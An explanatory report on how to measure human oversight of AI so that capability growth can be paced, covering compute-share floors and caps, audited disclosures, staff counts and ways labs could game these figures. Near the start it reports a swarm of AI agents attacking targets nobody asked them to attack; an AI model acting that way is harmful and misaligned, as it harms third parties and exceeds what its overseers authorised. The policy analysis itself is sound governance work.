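# Measuring human oversight capacity to set the pace of AI development

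## What a pacing rule needs from a measure of oversight

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, and use them to build the next ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that all three companies report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. People still have to provide human oversight, which means checking that work, watching how the models behave and correcting what goes wrong.

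A pacing rule lets AI capabilities advance only as fast as some stated condition allows. In 2026 many people in the industry came to favour the condition that capabilities grow no faster than people can oversee them. Without a number, a company couldn't break such a rule, and an outsider couldn't catch it doing so. The many candidate measures range from the computing power a company sets aside for safety research to the share of deliberately planted faults that its reviewers find.

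### The letter and the essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that capability development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Five days later, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

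The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, rather than asking for an immediate slowdown. These tools would provide an option to buy time and, among other things, "strengthen oversight". The signatories did not specify how much oversight they wanted or what unit to measure it in. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed, called this part of the wording "a little vague" in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Thomas listed what he would do with the time, including much better interpretability (research into what happens inside a model) and plenty of practice for independent auditors. His list is more concrete than the letter's, but it doesn't give amounts either. Another commenter in the same collection liked the comparison with a speed limit but had no idea how to measure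 one.

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that spending on risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He had changed his mind because he thought recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, had sped up sharply since the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

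Pacing, as Amodei describes it, leaves companies free to go on training models, provided they take "adequate time" to make them safe and outside evaluators confirm it. He proposes three steps:

- Each company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside it, roughly an employee's access.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
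- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

As listed, these steps include no unit for measuring oversight. Embedded evaluators could verify a count, but someone has to tell them what to count. Bodkin and colleagues do credit the essay with "capability checkpoints", but these settle only when to look at oversight, not how much is enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) grants that the steps sound appealing in the abstract, but adds that the details matter and that Anthropic will revise its proposals when they get in its way. Whether or not that is fair to Anthropic, it is a good reason to want a number, because a company can't quietly reinterpret a published figure as easily as the word "adequate".

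In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to scale up its models exceeded its ability to comply with its safety procedures. In a 2026 letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted that promise back to the company and declared that the time to pause had come. Without an agreed measure of either ability, nobody could show whether he was right. The question was still open in December, when Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Being Against Handoverism* that a plan by OpenAI's Boaz Barak for keeping humans in control depends on a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

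### What there is to count

Oversight capacity is how much AI behaviour and AI-made work people can check well enough to catch and correct serious problems in time. Approving changes without reading them does not count as checking. Timing matters because once a flaw in the research process reaches a trained model, fixing it can mean training the model again, as Bodkin and colleagues point out.

The definition stays close to one in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), who define capacity as the ability to understand the research process plus the resources for controlling it, such as human labour and monitoring tools. They distinguish capacity from the oversight a company achieves, since a company with good reviewers may still skip the review to save money or time. They also distinguish it from oversight demand, the amount of oversight the work needs, and call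 the difference between demand and achieved oversight the oversight gap. The gap can widen even if no reviewer leaves, because AI agents that work faster than people produce more code, experiments and decisions to check, and each decision may carry higher stakes. It can also narrow, for instance if better models make fewer errors.

Measures of oversight come in three kinds. Input measures count resources, throughput measures track how much checking takes place, and outcome measures test whether the checking works. An airport, for example, can count its screeners, calculate the share of bags they scan, or send testers through with fake weapons and record how many the screeners find. For an AI company, the equivalents might be the number of safety staff, the share of AI-written changes that a person reviewed, and the share of planted problems that overseers caught.

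The figures that are easiest to collect reveal the least about how well oversight works. Chan and colleagues rate researcher headcount and the distribution of computing power as relatively straightforward to track. Of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies, the retrospective takes the most effort. In a retrospective, a company determines how much review each of its known defects had received. This comes close to measuring outcomes, but only after the defects have got through. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together because each can make up for weaknesses in the others.

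A rule can use any measure to set a floor, a cap or a gate. A floor is a minimum for oversight, a cap is a maximum for capabilities work, and a gate is a condition that a company must meet before it takes the next step. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) tentatively suggests an example of each. The floor would reserve perhaps 25% of a company's computing power for safety research that it conducts in the open. The cap would limit how capable a model may be if a company wants to use it to automate AI research. The gate would let companies proceed only while outside assessors judge the risk to be low enough, for example under 1% existential risk per month.

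Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits as a gate on a smaller scale. The people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors without help from AI, and if they can't, work on that piece stops until they can. A 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successor is also a gate, and its condition is the passage of time.

A company can meet a fixed safety floor while its capabilities grow rapidly, and it can stay under a fixed capability cap while its reviewers quit. Linking safety to capabilities requires a more general rule.

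### The rule in symbols

Let C stand for the level of AI capability and O for measured oversight. The rule is then:

**C may rise only while O ≥ f(C)**

Here the function f gives the minimum acceptable oversight for each level of capability. Suppose, for illustration, that O is the share of planted faults that reviewers find, and that f is 80% for today's models and 90% for the next generation. If reviewers find 85%, the company may keep using its current models but may not yet move to the next generation.

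The formula doesn't specify the level at which to evaluate f, but under that reading a company has to use the level it is about to reach, which it must forecast before the model exists. Capability rises in jumps from one model to the next. If the company compared O with the requirement for its current model, the rule would let it build a far stronger model with oversight that is just good enough for the current one.

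O is an attempt to measure oversight capacity, so its definition has to specify the unit, who does the measuring and which model the test involves. The model matters because reviewers who find 85% of the faults planted in one model's work may find a smaller share in the work of a successor that writes subtler code.

C has no natural unit either. Lifland and colleagues suggest a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is another candidate. Both describe what a model can do, but the amount of oversight needed also depends on how much the model is doing. A company running a million agents could need far more checking than one running a thousand agents on the same model. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to follow. If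 they are right, C has to include the scale of use, or f needs a second input.

The function f gets the least attention and is probably the hardest part. A rule that 10% of staff must work on safety makes f flat, because the requirement is the same for weak and very strong models. If stronger models need more oversight, f has to slope upwards, and someone has to say how steeply without direct evidence from models that nobody has built. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures that could form part of O, on how far AI has taken over their research and how often people intervene. But Bodkin and colleagues found that neither company has proposed thresholds at which those figures would trigger limits, so neither has published an f.

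A working rule also has to cover what happens when O drops below the line after a model is in use. Under the escalation procedure that Bodkin and colleagues propose for comprehension audits, a unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to roll back the affected releases.

### Three tests for any candidate

Three questions help to sort the candidates for O. Can it be measured, so that two outsiders with decent access would get the same figure? Can it be gamed, meaning that a company could improve the figure without checking more work or checking it better? Is it meaningful, in that a company meeting the requirement shows that people can oversee more capable systems?

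The worry about gaming is known as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The law now usually takes a broader form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The government told emergency departments in English hospitals to deal with patients within four hours of arrival. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) describes patients who waited in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within the limit. The recorded waits looked fine because the clock started at the hospital door, which left out the time spent in ambulances.

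The same thing could happen in an AI company. If a rule counts the share of AI-written changes that a person has approved, the easiest way to comply is to approve faster. Outcome measures are harder to game, but a company that chooses its own planted faults can choose easy ones. A company can also game the capability measures, in this case by understating what its models can do, because the rule gives it more room to grow if they look weak. Lifland and colleagues want some of the capability tests kept private to make the scores harder to game.

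Some researchers doubt that any precise line can stay meaningful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one respondent said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger behind it. Lifland and colleagues call compute floors and capability caps imperfect proxies for lowering risk, and they think a direct limit on assessed risk would be ideal if done well. But they concede that such a limit is more exposed to a malicious or incompetent government, because risk assessment is subjective. A rule-maker who wants a figure that outsiders can verify may have to accept one that measures the danger only indirectly.

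### The example lab

A hypothetical lab shows how much a figure can differ from what it is meant to measure. The lab has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 100 work on safety. It uses 60% of its computing power for capabilities research, meaning work to make future models more capable, and 5% for safety research. The rest goes to other work, including serving customers. The lab produces four frontier models a year and gives outside evaluators 2,000 hours with each.

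Over one year, its computing power triples, the output of its AI agents grows tenfold, and every group of staff grows by 20%. The percentages of computing power and the evaluator hours stay the same.

| Example lab (invented figures) | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Safety staff | 100 | 120 |
| Safety share of staff | 10% | 10% |
| Total computing power (index) | 100 | 300 |
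| Computing power for capabilities research | 60 | 180 |
| Computing power for safety research | 5 | 15 |
| Evaluator hours, all four models | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| AI agents' output (index) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Agent output per safety worker | 1.0 | 8.3 |

The safety share of staff hasn't changed, so a 10% floor would show no problem. But agent output per safety worker has risen by a factor of 10 ÷ 1.2, or about 8.3. If the 100 safety workers could check half of the agents' output at the start of the year, 120 working at the same speed could check 6% of the output at the end.

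They might not work at the same speed. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why automation could help overseers: AI agents leave detailed logs, AI tools can do some of the checking, and handing over routine work frees people to review. They compare this with high-level programming languages, which let programmers write more complex software than they could in assembly code and still get roughly what they intended. If new tools let each safety worker check 8.3 times as much, equally well, the example lab still covers half of its agents' output. If the tools only triple the amount each worker checks, coverage falls to 18%, even though safety workers make up 10% of staff in both cases.

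## The share of computing power given to safety

The same chips can train a new model, run safety experiments or answer customers' questions, and AI companies rarely have enough of them. How a company divides its computing power, or compute, is therefore a fair guide to its priorities. Compute share is an input measure. A rule can set a minimum share for safety research, which OpenAI tried in 2023, or a maximum share for capabilities research.

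### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in Fortune that the team never got anything close to the promised 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it had to use the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between reassessments. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded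 the team ten months after making the pledge and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

It is hard to say when OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI was on schedule until it closed the team. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because former employees disclosed it.

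The wording had another weakness. "Secured to date" tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if the company had delivered the full amount, safety's share would have shrunk as its total compute grew. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, 20% of the July 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the company's compute after one year and about 2% after two. If the tripling continued for all four years, the share would fall to 0.25%.

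Anthropic has since published a share, though it has not committed to one. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the company thinks the public should be able to track. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development (R&D) compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Safety's share of the company's total compute must be smaller. If R&D took 70% of the total, for instance, safety would get about 4%. The figure also covers only one week, and a big training run starting the next week would have lowered the share.

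According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic itself cautioned that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't directly represent the total effort. This is a problem for any required minimum share. A person reading the logs of AI agents uses almost no compute but may be doing the lab's most useful oversight, and a lab that has to reach 20% can get there by running large safety experiments it doesn't need.

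### Verified disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, proposed that companies start by reporting how they use their compute and letting outside auditors check the reports (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026) explained how this could work and added a second part, in which companies move compute away from capabilities research.

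The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the number of GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), the type of chip and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also include the code, the datasets and links to any AI agent that started the job and any agents the job started. Entries for jobs that answer customers show which model was used, how much text it processed and whether the company will train on the result.

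Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and human staff then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it helps capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and the agents that a lab runs internally to help with the experiments or the training. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle because chips are spare, broken or newly installed.

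The result is a breakdown like the one below, which uses the proposal's own illustrative percentages.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

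Capabilities work is 66% in the first column and 20% in the second because the proposal counts customer use that feeds training as capabilities work. The 4% for other research is about 6% of all R&D compute in the example, which happens to match Anthropic's July figure.

The company publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and a list of discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of its non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30 of them, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen want all this to go through a channel where false statements are punished. They would start with the safety framework that frontier developers publish under California's SB 53 law and move to financial disclosures or dedicated regulation as soon as possible.

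Suppose that a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category really goes to capabilities research. The auditor's sample of 30 projects then has about a 96% chance of including at least one that is misclassified. If the hidden share is only 2%, the chance falls to about 45%. The auditor would also have to recognise the misclassified project from a description that the company wrote.

Auditors must also check that no compute is missing from the logs. Lifland treats this as a separate task from checking the logged jobs, and thinks nearly every pacing rule depends on it, since a company can evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Outsiders have to estimate a company's total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates for five leading developers, each with a 90% credible interval, a range with a 90% chance of containing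 the true figure if the model behind it is right. An auditor with access to a company's purchase and rental contracts should be able to do better.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. The importance of that error depends on what the 6% is a share of. If it is 6% of a company's total compute, a lab that reports using 15% for capabilities research could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than it reports. If it is 6% of the reported figure, the true number would be below 16%, a difference few people would object to.

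The share of computing power given to safety is easier to measure than most of what goes on inside an AI company, but the infrastructure for measuring it this way is still a proposal. Larsen and Dean wrote it in a hurry, and they say in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that they are not very confident in any given detail.

### The estimate of a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The intelligence explosion is the point at which AI systems improve AI at a runaway pace. They think a year's delay most likely wouldn't prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the time to put a more durable arrangement in place.

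*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two important assumptions in the model behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The first is that compute will grow by about 180% a year, nearly tripling, regardless of what else happens. The second is that AI systems will quickly acquire research taste, the judgement needed to pick worthwhile experiments, improving by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The median forecast for AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work is July 2027.

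In a modified version, ronbodkin separated out the part of research taste that is hard to measure and therefore hard to train, and let it improve by only half a standard deviation a year. This version puts the milestone in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if that part improves at the original rate of three standard deviations a year. Changing one contestable assumption moves the date by 20 months, which is longer than the delay the cap is supposed to produce. The estimate of a "year" therefore depends on one particular forecast, although a later starting date doesn't make the cap useless and might even give it longer to work.

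The assumption that compute growth is fixed may also be wrong. A capped lab would sell much more of its compute to customers. If they pay well, the lab can buy more chips, and 15% of a larger total is more compute for capabilities research.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab whose compute doubles every six months and which, at full speed, needs 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts. In the model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used for it. A lab that halves the share of its compute that goes to research therefore keeps 71% of its pace at any given date and level of capability, and finishes 4.1 months late. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because a slowed lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

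For a cut from 66% to 15%, the same equations give a delay of just over nine months. This is close enough to a year to make the estimate look reasonable, but it is weak confirmation because Gan takes the 18 months and several other inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumes the square root.

### A floor and a cap on the example lab

The example lab's compute grows from 100 units to 300 over the year. The table compares how the lab divides its compute at the end of the year under three conditions: no rule, a 20% minimum for safety, and a 15% cap on capabilities research. To meet the minimum, the lab takes compute only from capabilities research. Under the cap, it moves all the compute it frees to other work, such as serving customers.

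| Example lab (invented figures) | Start of year | End, no rule | End, 20% safety floor | End, 15% capabilities cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Capabilities research | 60 | 180 | 135 | 45 |
| Safety research | 5 | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| Everything else | 35 | 105 | 105 | 240 |

With the floor in place, compute for capabilities research still grows 2.25-fold, even though the safety share quadruples and safety researchers end the year with twelve times as much compute as they had at the start. To hold capabilities compute at 60 units, the lab would have to raise the safety share to 45% and take the entire increase from the capabilities share.

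A lab could meet the floor by taking the extra 15 points from customers instead of capabilities research. Research would then get its full 180 units, and progress wouldn't slow at all. Gan's paper examines this choice. Taking the compute from research delays every later milestone, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait for better models. In his baseline, customers are the better source if they would get more than 63.5% of all compute once the race to the endpoint is over. Below that share, some of the compute should come from research too.

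The cap works much faster. On its first day it cuts capabilities research from 60 units to 15. Growth in compute then raises it to 45 by the end of the year, a quarter below the original 60. Because the cap is a constant percentage, it delays growth without ending it. If compute keeps tripling every year, capabilities research returns to 60 units about 15 months after the cap began and reaches 135 after two years.

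In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues proposed combining the 25% minimum for safety research with a 70% minimum for serving outside users. Together, these minimums cap everything else at 5%, or 15 of the example lab's 300 units. They suggested raising or lowering the minimums as the government measured how fast capabilities were growing.

Neither kind of rule measures oversight. If C may rise only while O ≥ f(C), a cap slows C without taking O into account. A floor directs resources toward raising O, but more compute need not bring a proportional gain. Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety requires no dedicated compute (it comes from studying models already in use, for example), and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. On those assumptions, raising the share from 5% to 20% makes safety research 1.5 times as productive, but nobody has measured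 the real figure.

According to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei prefers blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project considers compute caps more promising for now, partly because they don't depend on anyone's assessment of risk. That is a reasonable argument for a cap, but it also means that complying with one shows only that a company is moving more slowly.

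### How a lab could game a share

The simplest way for a company to game the share is to call capabilities research something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that holds up when companies reframe their work to escape it. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would fully prevent this. They allow exceptions so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety, and because giving outside customers access spreads power and information about what models can do. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless research as capabilities work than let useful capabilities research slip through. They don't worry much about jobs that need little compute. If auditors still found the definition hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider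 dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

Some research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that gets agents to follow instructions more faithfully makes them both safer and more useful. A lab that must give safety a minimum share of its computing power has an incentive to count such work as safety. The disclosure scheme prevents this by counting it as capabilities, but a lab near its cap on computing power for capabilities will then be reluctant to do safety research that also improves its models, even if the research is excellent.

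Lifland and colleagues tried to avoid having to classify research as safety or capabilities. Under their 25% floor, auditors would check only whether the lab had published the code and outputs from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. A lab that hid capabilities research there would be giving it away to competitors. This is a clever deterrent, but any capability gains from honest safety research would also spread to everyone, and both effects would depend heavily on how limited the exceptions were.

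Customer use is a less obvious way around a cap. Over half the compute in the reallocated example goes to customers, and a company can train its next model on what they do with the current one, so the logs have to show whether each job feeds into training. But some customers have agreements under which the company keeps none of their data, and auditors would have no transcripts of those jobs to read. A lab could also have an outside firm run experiments and share the findings, or do its own research on a competitor's publicly available model. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about outside compute and misclassification, because both can happen without anyone lying outright.

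A lab can also raise its limit by increasing its total computing power. The example lab may use 45 units for capabilities research when it owns 300. If it rents another 100 and leaves them idle, the limit rises to 60, and the lab can do as much capabilities research as it did before the cap without breaking any rule. Leaving that many chips idle would be expensive and would show up in the disclosure, but using them to serve customers, even at a small loss, would look normal.

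Fixing the base would prevent this. One option in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) is to limit spending on compute for AI R&D to 10% of a company's total compute spending at the end of 2026. If the example lab started from that date and prices stayed the same, the limit would be 10 units however many chips it bought later. If chips became cheaper, the same money would buy more than 10 units, so a limit in chip-hours would be tighter than one in dollars.

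OpenAI's pledge also had a fixed base, but it set a minimum, which becomes trivially easy to meet as a company grows. A maximum with a fixed base becomes harder to stay within. A rule-maker who wants both kinds of limit to remain effective should tie the minimum to current compute and the maximum to a past amount.

### Better algorithms

Even a perfectly audited cap limits only compute, and models also improve through better algorithms. A new algorithm might let a lab reach the same capability with half the compute. In the example lab, capabilities research ends the year with a quarter less compute than it started with, and a one-third improvement in efficiency is enough to make up for that. On this view, a compute cap gets weaker every month, at a rate the regulator doesn't control.

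The proposers reply that better algorithms themselves come from compute. Researchers have to try out their ideas, and most of the trying happens on the same chips that the cap restricts. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the argument with a simple equation that he takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45**

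Labour here includes the work of AI agents. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's research sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that faster researchers give a company a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. When he counts this extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. If he is right, restricting R&D compute would have removed a large part of the acceleration.

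At the end of the year, the cap leaves the example lab 45 units for capabilities research instead of 180. With the same labour, the equation gives software progress 46% slower than it would have been without the cap. But progress is only 12% slower than at the start of the year, and a 27% increase in labour would make up that difference. The lab can't get that increase just by running more agents, because agents that help with capabilities research use the capped compute. It could, however, hire people or use better algorithms to get more work from its agents per chip. So the reply is right that a cap slows algorithmic progress, but it doesn't show that a constant cap can keep up with the progress that remains.

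Evidence from before AI took over much of the research favours the proposers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, where investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so slower growth in compute means slower growth in capability. But the model assumes that software can't improve itself in a runaway loop without more compute, so the result can't show whether a cap would stop such a loop, which is what supporters of a cap fear most.

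The proposal covers experiments as well as large training runs for the same reason. Lifland warns that a rule that only delays training would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep discovering improvements, which would accumulate unused until the next permitted run, and thieves or competitors may obtain them in the meantime. In the reaction to Amodei, he estimates that delaying a model's main training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

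A waiting period before a lab may use its newest model for AI research directly limits the quality of the models doing that research, which a compute cap does not. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as similarly good or slightly better. Political feasibility aside, they would use both, the cap to slow progress immediately and the delay for its longer-term effects.

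## The share of staff and budget given to safety

Companies can move staff as well as chips into safety work. On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described several steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. One was to move more than 100 technical employees out of teams that advance capabilities, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). They came from pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text), reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which it learns from rewards) and inference (running the finished model). Their new projects are in alignment (trying to make models behave as their developers intend), security, monitoring and safeguards.

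A staff share is an input measure, like a compute share, and it has the advantage that everyone understands what a person is.

### Anthropic's transfer of 100 people

Rojas doesn't give Anthropic's total staff, so the share transferred can't be calculated directly. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) describes an Anthropic survey, published in October, that 1,334 employees answered. If the company had only that many employees, the 100 transferred would be 7.5% of staff, which is a rough upper limit. The real share is probably a good deal lower, because staff surveys rarely reach everyone. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees, for example, it would be 2%.

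The number of people who worked on safety before the move may be a more useful figure than the share of all staff. A hundred newcomers would increase a safety staff of 200 by half, but a staff of 1,000 by only a tenth. The share of the pretraining team that has left would also be useful, since it affects how much the move slows capabilities research.

Several other details are missing from Rojas's account:

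- He doesn't break the 100 down by destination.
- Dozens of employees had already moved from the same teams in recent months, "for the indefinite future", but he gives no term for the new group.
- He describes a move to new projects, which leaves open whether people also change managers.
- He mentions no limit on hiring replacements.

The last of these matters most. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Even if the 1,334 survey respondents were the whole company, about 890 of them would have joined in that year, or 17 a week across all jobs. At that pace Anthropic could hire 100 replacements in six weeks. They wouldn't know the company's systems as well as the people they replaced, but a transfer reduces capabilities work for long only if the company leaves the old posts empty.

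The four destinations also contribute differently to oversight capacity. People who work on monitoring add to it directly. Security staff mainly protect models from theft, and safeguards staff mainly stop customers from misusing them. Alignment researchers may reduce the amount of bad behaviour that overseers have to catch, but this lowers the demand for oversight and doesn't raise the capacity. All 100 people could be doing important safety work while only a few of them check what AI systems do.

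### A third of the budget

The best-known target for safety spending is at least a third of AI research and development budgets. In October 2023, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with more than 20 co-authors, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend that share on safety and ethical use. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a revised version published in the journal Science in May 2024, estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

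The call to spend a third on safety was meant to make safety spending comparable with spending on capabilities, and wasn't based on an estimate of how much safety work was needed. It stated a priority clearly enough, but a rule would need more detail, starting with a definition of "ethical use".

A third of the budget is also very different from a third of the staff, because so much of the money goes to compute. Suppose that compute makes up half of an R&D budget and that safety gets 6% of that compute, as at Anthropic in July. Safety would then need 61% of all other spending to reach a third of the total. If compute makes up 70% of the budget, safety would need 97% of the rest. A company that gives safety so little of its compute can't realistically reach the target by hiring, so a minimum safety share of the budget is largely a minimum share of compute.

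Even so, staff are expensive. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the average cost per employee at more than $100,000 a month. At that rate, 100 people cost at least $120 million a year, and experienced researchers may well cost more.

### Public counts of safety staff

Public figures for safety staff at the leading companies are old or indirect, and people have produced them in ways that make comparison difficult.

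Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated from memory that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, and that about 16 were left (Sharon Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, Fortune, 2024). He counted only people working on that long-term problem, so his figure would leave out most of those who dealt with everyday misuse.

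In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote that their team had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% so far in 2024. That is fast, but the percentages don't show how many people the team added or whether the rest of the company grew faster.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the AI safety field has roughly 600 people in technical work and 500 in other roles such as policy. McAleese listed organisations and estimated the number of full-time safety workers at each. This method is consistent, but it depends on an outsider's guess about the size of each team.

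Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI risks, but he didn't say what fraction. A regulator couldn't use any of these figures to work out whether a company met a 10% floor today, let alone a floor of a third.

### The White House deadlines

On 3 December 2026, US officials met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the six companies that had signed the White House's AI accord in September. At the government's request, each company promised to have an in-house safety team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promise doesn't specify a minimum number of people, a budget or qualifications.

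Two people could presumably count as a team under this commitment. Anthropic already has an alignment team that tests its models, so it may not have to hire or move anyone. The commitment could make more difference at a company that has no such team.

The other commitments don't specify a size either. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is also to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of December and have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies' deadlines do let outsiders check in January whether a team and an auditor exist. A later agreement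 could specify a size, but its drafters would first have to decide whom to count.

### Who counts as safety staff

A company can get its total headcount from the payroll in minutes, but the payroll won't show which of those people do safety work.

Job titles are a poor guide to how many staff work on safety, because many jobs mix safety with other work. Anthropic's *Alignment* team page describes researchers who study the risks of AI models and test whether the models stay honest and harmless. The same team designs the "ideal persona" for Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. A better persona may make Claude safer, and surely also makes it a better product. If an auditor classified people as strictly as Dean and Larsen would classify computing jobs, much of an alignment team might not count as safety staff.

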